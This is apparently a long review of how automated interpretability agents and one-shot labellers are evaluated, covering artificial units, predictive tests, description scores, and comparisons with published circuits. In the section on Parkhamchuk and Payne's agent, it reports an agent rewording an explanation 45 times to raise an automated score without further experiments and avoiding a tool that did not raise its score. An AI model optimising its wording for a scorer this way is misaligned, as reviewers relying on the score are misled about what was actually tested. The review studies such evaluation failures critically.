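| Both attributes | MAIA-style agent | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either attribute | MAIA-style agent | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Each group has only five classifiers, so one success changes a rate by 20 percentage points, which makes SAIA's 80% and 20% rough figures. The difference between the groups still makes sense given how the self-test works.

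Suppose SAIA concludes that a bench detector relies on wood. That conclusion predicts high scores for all ten wooden benches. If the detector actually needs both wood and a beach, the wooden benches in parks and streets will score low, and SAIA has to investigate further. If the detector responds to either wood or a beach, all ten wooden benches score high, and the metal and plastic benches score low unless they are on a beach. Even if one is, the description still predicts 19 of the 20 results correctly, so SAIA has little reason to continue.

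The evidence for "wood" would then look excellent. Every wooden bench activates the detector, and replacing the wood with metal in a picture of a park lowers the score, so the effect is causal. No single example is misleading, but together they miss half of the rule, which would show up in images that nobody testing the hypothesis had a reason to make, such as a metal bench on a beach. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a test that fits the current guess can disprove it when the true rule is narrower, but not when it is broader.

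SAIA failed on four of the five either-or classifiers. Its developers suggest that stopping after finding one attribute probably explains these poor results, but early stopping can account for at most one of the failures, because SAIA found neither attribute in the other three. For the bench detector, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, and SAIA apparently mistook features that often occur with the attribute for the attribute itself.

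### Newer agents on known circuits

FIND, MAIA and SAIA used models from 2023 and 2024, but weak testing remains a problem with later models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks that earlier researchers had trained to follow short known programs, such as counting or sorting. The networks' circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task, had 163 components whose roles the team could trace to the programs.

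The agent observed each component, proposed a function for it, and tested the proposal by changing the component's activity. It chose the correct one of five role labels for 67% to 79% of components, depending on which language model it used. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 44%. The agent's written descriptions scored 0.25 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Khan and colleagues traced the failures mainly to how the agents tested their hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always followed from what the agent had observed. The test plans were weaker, with average scores between 1.24 and 1.71 out of 2. In one example from the benchmark, an agent claimed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words, but the experiment it planned did not test whether the component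 combined information, so a positive result would have seemed to support the whole claim.

The team also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without their step-by-step procedure. It tested causes in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the answer from the sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet it described the overall task correctly as often as the agent that followed the procedure, in about 77% of cases. So a reviewer can't infer from a correct summary of what a circuit does that the agent tested how it works.

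### What artificial units leave out

The known answers are approximate. FIND's concept functions rely on another language model, Vicuna-13B, to judge whether a word is related to the concept. Related words scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words 0.08, but the "hiking" function gave its own related words only 0.38, and the "art" function gave random words 0.46. An agent could lose marks for accurately describing what these functions did.

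The choice of concepts also makes artificial units easier to name than many real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues used only concepts that their detector could find reliably. This excluded both low-level patterns, such as edges, and visual similarities between different things, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle tyres. If a unit responds to that pattern and its exemplars show flowers and bicycles, an agent might name the two objects and miss the pattern. MAIA's forced-choice results provide no evidence about how often that happens.

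Real units can also have mixed responses, as in the bow-tie example, whereas MAIA's artificial units respond to at most two concepts. An artificial unit's activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is present, so the images that activate it most are the clearest pictures of that concept. Tests on artificial units will therefore tend to make selected exemplars look more trustworthy than they are.

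Success on artificial systems may not carry over to real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, narrowly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team then tested both on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. The reference answers came from the team's own experiments. Claude described eight components correctly and Gemini one. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompanied the right answer for its cause.

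## Tests on real model components: do the descriptions predict new activations?

Researchers can test a description of a real unit by checking whether it predicts the unit's responses to new inputs, even though they have no known answer to compare it with. If a unit detects masks, new pictures of masks should activate it and pictures of buses shouldn't. This test removes one source of selection, because the agent can't leave out results that contradict its description. The strength of the evidence depends on who chooses the new inputs and how the results are scored.

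### The test of MAIA's descriptions

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran a predictive test on their 300 units, drawn at random from three vision models: ResNet-152; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Each unit had a description from MAIA and one from MILAN, the one-shot captioning model. Human experts also described a quarter of the units.

A new instance of GPT-4 read each description and wrote 14 prompts for an image generator, seven for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. For "intricate masks", the first seven included a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral ones included a red bus and a field of flowers. Three descriptions produced a pool of 42 prompts. Another instance of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts in the pool that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst, regardless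 of which description they were written for. The team generated the images, measured the unit's activation on each, and averaged the activations separately for the best-fitting and worst-fitting prompts. A description predicts well if the average is high for the best-fitting prompts and low for the worst-fitting ones.

MAIA's descriptions separated the two groups better than MILAN's in all three models. The gap between the averages was 2.17 for MAIA and 1.57 for MILAN in ResNet-152, and 1.66 and 1.05 in CLIP. For DINO, the paper gives MAIA's neutral average as 0.54, but its layer-by-layer results imply −0.22. Using that figure, the gap was 2.15 for MAIA and 1.35 for MILAN. The experts' gaps were 2.81 in ResNet-152, 2.20 in DINO and 1.40 in CLIP, but they cover only about 25 units per model.

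The results vary much more between layers than between methods. The last three columns below show the gap for each method.

| Layer | Units | MAIA, images expected to activate | MAIA, neutral images | MAIA gap | MILAN gap | Expert gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 conv. 1 | 10 | 7.28 | 3.53 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152 res. 1 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-152 res. 3 | 25 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 2.01 |
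| ResNet-152 res. 4 | 30 | 7.10 | 1.74 | 5.36 | 3.37 | 5.90 |
| DINO MLP 3 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | −0.06 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| DINO MLP 9 | 25 | 6.31 | −0.81 | 7.12 | 4.65 | 9.70 |
| CLIP res. 1 | 10 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.03 | −0.24 | −0.50 |
| CLIP res. 4 | 40 | 4.90 | 1.39 | 3.51 | 2.26 | 3.63 |

In the last block of ResNet-152 (res. 4), images matching MAIA's descriptions activated the units about four times as strongly as neutral images. In CLIP's first block (res. 1), the average activations were 2.10 for matching images and 2.07 for neutral ones, so the descriptions were practically useless for predicting activations. In DINO's third layer, the neutral images activated the units slightly more than the matching ones. The exemplars would not alert a reviewer to these failures, because the retrieval function returns 15 images for every unit and an agent can nearly always find something they have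 in common.

The experts also failed in these early layers, so the task itself may be the problem. Some units respond to edges or textures, which are hard to name or to request from an image generator. In ResNet-152's third block, however, the experts' gap was more than three times MAIA's. This suggests that MAIA missed something a person could find, although the experts described only about six units in that block.

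A small gap is also hard to interpret without knowing how strongly a layer's units normally respond. The table doesn't include that or the spread between units. The overall averages mostly reflect the layers with large activations. In ResNet-152, for example, the 60 units in the first three blocks contributed only about 8% of MAIA's total separation.

The team also tested MAIA with restricted tools on the units that the experts had described. In CLIP, MAIA's gap was 0.44 when it had only the dataset exemplars (the images with the highest activations) and 1.87 when it had only generated images. In ResNet-152, the two gaps were much closer, at 1.99 and 2.23. At least in CLIP, then, exemplars were a poorer basis for a description than experiments. However, the test images were also generated, which may have favoured descriptions developed on generated images.

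### What the test can miss

Rott Shaham and colleagues caution that their test mainly discriminates between labelling procedures, and that it is informative only if those procedures lead to relevant prompts. The test can therefore show which of several descriptions is best without showing that any of them is right. Suppose a unit responds to feathers, but MAIA, MILAN and the expert all describe it as a mask detector. Many of the generated masks will have feathers and the buses won't, so all three descriptions will show a clear gap in activation between masks and buses. If one of the descriptions had been "feathers", the pool would also have contained birds and feather boas, and that description would probably have shown a larger gap than the others.

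The neutral images are also easy to distinguish, since telling a mask from a red bus requires only a rough idea of what a unit does. SAIA's test of its own conclusions is more demanding in this respect, because both groups of images contain the same object and differ only in the suspected attribute.

MAIA's mistaken underwater description would probably pass this test. Because it is specific to one underwater picture, it would lead to seven similar pictures, which should activate the unit strongly, and seven unrelated ones, which shouldn't. None of the 14 pictures would show that the unit also responds to many scenes on land.

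### What a description score measures

Researchers use many scores for descriptions, and some can't detect obvious errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 scores into a common mathematical form and tests whether each can distinguish a correct description from one that is too broad or too narrow.

Perhaps the most common human check is to show raters the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. In their example, a unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall because both cover the dogs and the cat. Precision, the share of matching inputs that activate the unit, doesn't penalize descriptions that are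 too narrow. "Dog" gets perfect precision because both dogs activate the unit, even though the description omits the cat. A reviewer who agrees that an agent's best exemplars match the description is estimating recall from a small sample, and would accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

The team turned this example into two sanity checks. They started with the correct concept for a unit and a list of the inputs that contained it. In the first check, they randomly deleted half the list to imitate a description that was too narrow. In the second, they randomly added as many wrong inputs as there were right ones to imitate a description that was too broad. A score passed if it fell noticeably in more than 90% of cases in every version of both checks.

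Five scores passed:

- Pearson correlation between the concept's presence and the activation
- cosine similarity, a close relative of correlation
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- intersection over union, the number of inputs that both match and activate divided by the number that do either
- the area under the precision-recall curve

Adding wrong inputs never lowered recall. Accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly, failed both checks because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and any description classifies those correctly.

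Oikarinen and colleagues class MAIA's test as a close variant of the mean activation difference, which compares average activation on inputs with and without the concept. This score fell in only about 60% of cases when the description was too narrow. To see why, suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 1% of images and 0 on the rest, and a description covers only half of the activating images. The average is still 1 on images that match the description. On all others it rises from 0 to 0.005, so the score drops from 1 to 0.995, while correlation would drop from 1 to about 0.71. The mean difference therefore barely drops when a description is too narrow, which is the kind of error MAIA made with the underwater image.

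Generated images make this problem hard to avoid. Researchers know that an image generated from "mask" should contain a mask, but they don't know which of the other images also contain one. Their list of matching images is therefore incomplete, so they tend to choose scores that ignore missing matches. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining the two.

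Mixing the top inputs with random ones isn't enough either. When half the sample came from the strongest 0.2% of activations and half was random, correlation failed the check for overly broad descriptions. The team says this explains why Huang and colleagues (2023) found low F1 scores for descriptions of language-model neurons, even though those descriptions had scored very well on such a mixed sample.

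A score can pass the checks and still have flaws. Cosine similarity, for example, is sensitive to a constant background activation. The team also compared the scores on units with known functions, such as the output units of classifiers. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, reaching 0.88 out of a perfect 1. The mean activation difference reached 0.70 and recall 0.67.

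### MAIA under a stricter score

A related group, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), then used correlation to evaluate MAIA's descriptions in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, which also appeared as *Beyond Top Activations*. They ran MAIA on 100 random units in each of two image classifiers. For each description, two online workers marked which of 90 images contained the concept. The team chose images likely to be informative and corrected for that choice statistically, which cut the labelling cost about 30-fold. Combining the workers' answers while allowing for their errors cut it roughly another fivefold. Together, these reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

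MAIA's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.125 with the units' activations. Linear Explanations, which in this test picked one concept per unit from a fixed list, averaged 0.195. CLIP-Dissect, which uses the CLIP model to match concepts from a fixed list to images, averaged 0.160. Even the highest correlation, 0.195, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in activation, and MAIA's accounts for less than 2%. The workers mislabelled about 13% of images in a pilot, and such errors probably lowered the correlations for every method.

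Half of these results used predictions from an image-text model, SigLIP, to correct the workers' answers. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so the correction may have favoured it. Without the correction, Linear Explanations still led MAIA, by 0.178 to 0.122 in one classifier and 0.151 to 0.094 in the other.

Oikarinen and colleagues think MAIA and another language-model-based method did poorly partly because both focus on the strongest activations and write descriptions too specific to cover weaker ones. Linear Explanations was the only method in the study that fitted the whole range of activations. The quality of the language-model methods' descriptions also varied more from unit to unit. The workers weren't experts, which may have favoured simple labels. The team expects the language-model methods to do better on sparse-autoencoder features, whose top activations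 should be more representative.

This is consistent with the MAIA team's finding. In an automated version of the correlation test, MAIA scored higher than MILAN in both classifiers (0.140 vs. 0.092 and 0.150 vs. 0.019). MAIA did better than the method its developers compared it with, but worse than simpler methods they didn't include.

### One-shot labels, an agent and experts on language-model features

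Parkhamchuk and Payne studied features of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, in a project that began in autumn 2025. They started with Delphi, a widely used one-shot labelling library from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and checked its explanations of the first 50 features in one sparse autoencoder. They wanted each explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, have clear boundaries, hold in edge cases, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and fit into one or two sentences.

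Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the inputs of features that were better explained by their effect on the next word. Three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word explanation that the researchers replaced with a 14-word one. Only two were factually wrong. One described a feature that responded to tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings". The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the criteria, which Parkhamchuk and Payne set and applied themselves.

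They then built an agent to fix these failures. It could sample weak as well as strong activations, write inputs designed to disprove its own hypothesis, and raise or lower a feature's activation while the model generated text. Human interpretability researchers also wrote explanations, with access to similar tools. A language model scored all three sets of explanations. For the detection score, it used the explanation to judge which sentences activated the feature, and for the fuzzing score, it judged whether highlighted tokens were the activating ones. A third score used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning.

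| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The difference between Delphi and the agent is too small to rank them on 27 features. The surprising result is the experts' low score.

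In some runs, pursuing a higher score distorted the agent's investigation. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then rephrased its explanation 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. In several other runs, it reached a correct explanation, kept refining it, and ended with a worse one. It rarely used the tool for changing a feature's activation because the results didn't raise its score, although this was the best way to find features that mainly affect the output. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

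The final explanation was chosen from 45 wordings because it scored highest, but a reviewer who saw only the explanation and its score would not know that. The improvement might reflect only how one language model responds to the wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the one with the highest score. The script beat both Delphi and the full agent.

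### Whether the scorer or the experts were at fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better but that the scorer penalised their strengths. The strongest activations often looked clean and suggested one pattern, but the weaker ones, more than 98% of all activations, were much noisier. Experts who tried to cover the weaker activations added qualifications that the scorer had trouble applying.

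The scores for one feature support this account. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A scorer that applied the experts' explanation correctly should have recognised every sentence that Delphi's caught. It could have lost marks only on inactive sentences that contained "thus far" or "to date", and these would have to be common in the test to explain such a large drop. The scorer more likely misapplied the experts' explanation.

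Another low score came from describing a feature's effect on the output instead of the inputs that activate it. The experts explained the feature as anticipating a next word related to applications and scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. Detection measures how well an explanation predicts which inputs activate a feature, so a correct explanation of its effect on the output can still score badly.

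The experts may have been at fault on other features. Their explanation of one feature, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, which is below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate in manual testing, but they don't describe an independent test with new readers. Meeting the paper's own criteria doesn't show that the explanation was accurate, since the experts wrote it to meet them. An explanation that a language model can't apply may also confuse a human reviewer. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored both the expert and the automated explanations, and it may have been better at applying the automated ones because it wrote them.

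The researchers offer a third possibility, that the features themselves limit the score. The best explanation averaged 91.6% for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7% where no token accounted for even a tenth. They call the experts' result weak evidence that all methods are near a limit, but the experts' low scores can't show that the other methods had reached one, and the script's success shows that scores could still rise. In a fairer test, people who hadn't seen the feature would predict its response to inputs drawn from the whole range of activations, once with each explanation.

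### Agents that refine and verify descriptions

Newer agents have reportedly improved their descriptions by testing and revising them. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes agents that test new text sequences and revise their explanations based on the resulting activations. On features that are hard to interpret, their explanations predicted activations with 7.7% greater accuracy than those from existing methods. One of these features turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism, which the researchers hadn't recognised at first.

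The size of the gain depends on the test. Han and colleagues compared explanations from their agent, SAGE, with those from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, on 10 features in each of 12 layers. One score measured how often text written from the explanation activated the feature. Averaged over the layers, it was 0.30 for Neuronpedia and 0.59 for SAGE. The other score measured how well the explanation predicted activations on held-out text, and the gain was smaller, from 0.64 to 0.71. SAGE spends its runs writing text that should activate the feature, which is close to what the first score measures. A narrow description can also do well on that score, because it only has to produce some of the text that activates the feature.

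However, SAGE's narrower descriptions sometimes corrected errors. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

*InterpAgent*, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, produced a refined description that beat the original one-shot description for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model it used. But each comparison included up to four refined descriptions and only one original. If all five were equally good and varied independently, a refined one would win 80% of the time by chance. With Claude Sonnet 4, the original won 16.7% of comparisons and each refined version won between 16.7% and 23.3%, close to an even split. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than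 any single refined version.

The refined versions may still be better than the original. They often resemble one another, as with four variants of "informal French" for one feature, so their chances of winning aren't independent. If the original is equally good, it should then win more than 20% of contests. Comparing it with only the final version would test directly whether the refined description is better.

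Filtering can raise an average in a similar way. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a pipeline that proposes labels for vision units and generates images to check them. It measures the fraction of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit, "curly dense coat" passed at 0.98, while "small round beards" reached only 0.26, although both labels came from images with high activations.

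In one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best competing method. Without verification, SIEVE's average was 72.9%. But verification discards every label below the initial average, then recomputes the average from the rest. If half the labels scored 90% and half 56%, the average would rise from 73% to 90% without any label improving. Reviewers benefit from seeing fewer poor labels, but the higher average describes only the labels that were kept. The average also measures only precision, so a verified label can still omit most of what a unit responds to.

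Liu and colleagues use a harder test in DAFI, their September 2026 agent for sparse-autoencoder features. DAFI's input score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that leave it inactive, so a description must do well on both to score highly. If a description is slightly too narrow, some near misses should activate the feature and lower the score. The test would still not detect an unrelated second meaning, because nobody would think to write a near miss about it.

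DAFI scored 91.4% on 100 features, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. DAFI's descriptions scored 82.1% before refinement, so refinement added about nine points. DAFI runs up to ten rounds and picks the best one using the same scores that guide its revisions, so some of the gain may come from a round that scored well by chance. It also recalculates the activation threshold for each description, so the standard can change with the wording. A final test on new prompts, with a fixed threshold, would show how much of the improvement remains.

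Liu and colleagues also tested how features affect the model's output. Among 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both their inputs and their effects, the two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7%. One feature responded to text about tourism, but raising its activation promoted the names of particular destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". An agent could correctly predict when either feature activates and show a reviewer representative examples, but the reviewer would still not know how the feature affects the output.

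## Comparison with explanations published by human experts

Another way to check an agent is to give it part of a model that human experts have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses. Their agent appeared to match the experts fairly well, but they found several reasons why a match is weaker evidence than it seems.

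### Six published circuits

An attention head is a component of a language model that uses information from earlier words to help process the current word. Researchers look for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that can account for how a model performs a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on this sentence but replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from a version in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is faithful to the model's behaviour.

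This task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, performs it using 26 heads in seven classes. For example, "name mover" heads copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. The table shows how many components and roles Haklay and colleagues took from each published analysis.

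| Task | Model | What the model must do | Components | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Name the recipient | 18 | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | Name the recipient | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Continue "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Supply the third letter | 8 | 3 |
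| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Give the colour of an object mentioned earlier | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Name the object in a given box | 61 | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time with three kinds of measurement. Attention maps showed which words a head drew on. The "logit lens" translated a component's output into the words it made more likely. Patching replaced a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measured how the model's prediction changed. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component, which implies about 450 investigations, or roughly three for each of the 140 components. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones. A language model also grouped the components by function so that the team could compare the groups with the experts' groups.

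The team's one-shot system did about as well as the agent. The published roles may be obvious from the first measurements, or Claude may have known or guessed them. The experiments may also have improved the descriptions in ways the comparison didn't measure.

Experiments did help on circuits that had no published explanation. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from their agent, the share of tasks it described correctly fell from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. The two agents differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that the famous circuits were too easy to guess.

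### When the expert answer is doubtful

In their analysis of Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues labeled one attention head a "previous-token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of passages. Scoring agents on agreement with the published label would reward them for repeating it and could penalize them for describing the head accurately.

Haklay and colleagues found a larger problem in entity tracking. The published analysis labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about and copy it to the end of the prompt. The team checked all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 heads attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half of them. One head did so in 17% of examples, and in 66% the top-ranked word in its output was an object from the wrong box.

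The results of a causal test were more consistent with the "value fetcher" label. The team replaced each head's activity with activity from an altered prompt and counted how often this raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1%, which would suggest that the head had been lowering that probability. This happened in no more than 18% of examples for any head. However, a head with almost no effect would also pass this test. The label may describe the heads' combined effect better than it describes each head. If so, an agent examining one head at a time could be right to disagree with it.

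The reference answers are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small, but the reference answer covers 18 of them. They also wrote that their tests pointed to remaining gaps in their understanding. In the entity-tracking reference, one head appears under three of the four roles, so a grouping that gives each head a single role cannot reproduce it.

### The route to a matching conclusion

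Comparing only the final descriptions doesn't show whether two researchers reached the same conclusion in very different ways. Haklay and colleagues print part of an agent's run on one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9. Before the agent designed any experiments, it received results showing that in the first three prompts the head placed 81% to 87% of its attention on the recipient's name, and that its output strongly favoured that name. The agent first hypothesised that the head identifies the person who isn't giving and promotes that person's name.

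The agent then planned tests with other verbs, a different order of names and a third person. Its final description kept the main idea of the first hypothesis, but extended it from giving to actions in general and restricted it to human names. The restriction may be a real discovery, but comparison with the published label can't confirm it, because the label doesn't cover companies or other non-human recipients.

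The agent also concluded that the head carries positional information rather than the identity of a name. This is hard to reconcile with the published account, in which the head copies the name itself. A reviewer who saw only that the agent had correctly identified a name mover would miss this disagreement and any fault that appears only when someone reruns the code. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to design such tests a key advantage over the one-shot system, but they had no way to reward it in their scores.

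### Memorisation and informed guessing

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the GPT-2 small circuit, giving it one example sentence but no experiments or web access. Claude named the paper on the circuit and listed the heads by number. For five of the six roles in the reference answer, its list included all 16 heads and only two wrong ones.

While analysing the circuit, Claude didn't say that it recognised the task. Most of the descriptions didn't use the published terms, although the one-shot system described head 9 in layer 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. The descriptions from both systems also contained errors, even though Claude could recite the published findings. Neither the different wording nor the errors rule out memorisation, although a reviewer might reasonably take them as signs of independent work.

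The judge, GPT-5, also had some knowledge of the circuit. It recalled several heads correctly but attributed the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A judge that already knows the answer could read it into a vague description, which is a reason to have people check a sample of its marks.

An agent's explanation can also match a published one that the agent doesn't remember. Claude said in every trial that it didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, yet it often outlined a process much like the published one. In the printed example, early heads link objects to boxes, middle heads carry the information forward, and late heads retrieve the object. Claude placed retrieval in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. But the agent is told the location of each head it studies, so it only has to guess the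 function. Labelling every component in this circuit a retriever would match the published role for 40 of the 61 components.

Khan and colleagues left both versions of indirect object identification out of their benchmark because of the risk of memorisation. For their test on Llama-3-8B, they chose a circuit whose analysis appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models they used. This makes recall unlikely, but an agent could still guess a component's role from its position and the task.

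### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude was using the experimental results at all. They shuffled each set of results at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the systems received the true results, and at α = 1 they received only shuffled ones. For an attention map, shuffling moves the weights to the wrong words. The team tried α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 on the GPT-2 small circuit, with three repeats. Both systems' accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially.

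Accuracy fell when the results were pure noise, which shows that the results influenced Claude's answers. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, accuracy should have stayed high. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because the true pattern may still be visible in noisy results. Suppose a head places 87% of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.7, the mixture leaves about 26% on that name and moves about 61% to a random word. In a single prompt, the random word looks more important. Over ten prompts, the larger weight would land on different words while the 26% always fell on the recipient, so a careful analyst with no prior knowledge could find the pattern.

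Prior knowledge would make the same pattern easier to find. If Claude expected a head that attends to the recipient, it could pick out the 26% and dismiss the rest. Accuracy would stay flat in both cases. The fall in accuracy at high noise doesn't show how Claude reached its answers from clean results either, because strongly misleading results might overturn an answer that Claude would otherwise have given from memory.

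The team could separate these explanations more clearly by giving the agent coherent results from a different head, which would support a definite alternative answer. For example, it could replace a name mover's results with those of an induction head, which helps continue repeated patterns. The agent would then describe an induction head if it followed the evidence, but still describe a name mover if it relied on memory.

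### Swapping the weights of components

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, then giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads in a circuit, the team made two separate swaps. One exchanged the weights that determine which words a head attends to (KQ), and the other exchanged the weights that determine what information it passes on (OV). They measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged, and defined the distance between two heads as

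½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

averaged over 40 examples.

They then used a silhouette score to measure how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, *a* is the average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and these scores are averaged over all heads. The grouping's score approaches 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, is near 0 when they overlap, and is negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

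| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
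| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems grouped heads better than chance on every task. On average they did worse than the experts on four tasks and about as well on coloured objects, where the experts' own groups scored only 0.02. The expert scores are modest on every task, perhaps because the published groups are loose or because the swap is a rough measure of function. Heads in different layers receive different inputs, so a head might stop working when given another head's weights, even if both do the same job.

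The best runs look better than the averages, and Haklay and colleagues suggest that users could run a system several times and keep the most coherent grouping. This would be another form of selection, and it helps only if more coherent groupings are also more accurate. In four of the five tasks, runs with more coherent groups also tended to agree more with the experts (rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74). For Pythia-160M the correlation was 0.03, so choosing the most coherent run would have barely improved agreement.

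The check evaluates only how the agent groups heads, so an agent could pass by correctly putting three heads together and still misdescribe what all three do. The check also can't resolve the doubt about the previous-token head in Pythia-160M, because that head is the only member of its published group. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that leaves some of the pitfalls unsolved, including the question of how the agent reached its answer.

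### Experiments that did not decide the answer

A reviewer may find sensible hypotheses, relevant tests and a correct conclusion in an agent's log, but still not know whether the tests affected the conclusion. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) shows why reading one run more carefully can't settle this. Two agents could produce identical logs and answers on the same data, even though only one would have changed its answer if the data had been different. Telling them apart requires changing the data and running the agents again.

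Zhang and Li tested agents on biology questions with edited datasets that either removed the evidence for the correct answer or made it point to a different one. On 18 questions, agents built on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without any data. Only 41% of their answers were correct, responded to the removal of the evidence, and followed the evidence when it pointed to a different answer. In one run, an agent noticed that the dataset no longer contained the gene PECAM1 but chose it anyway because it was the only option left.

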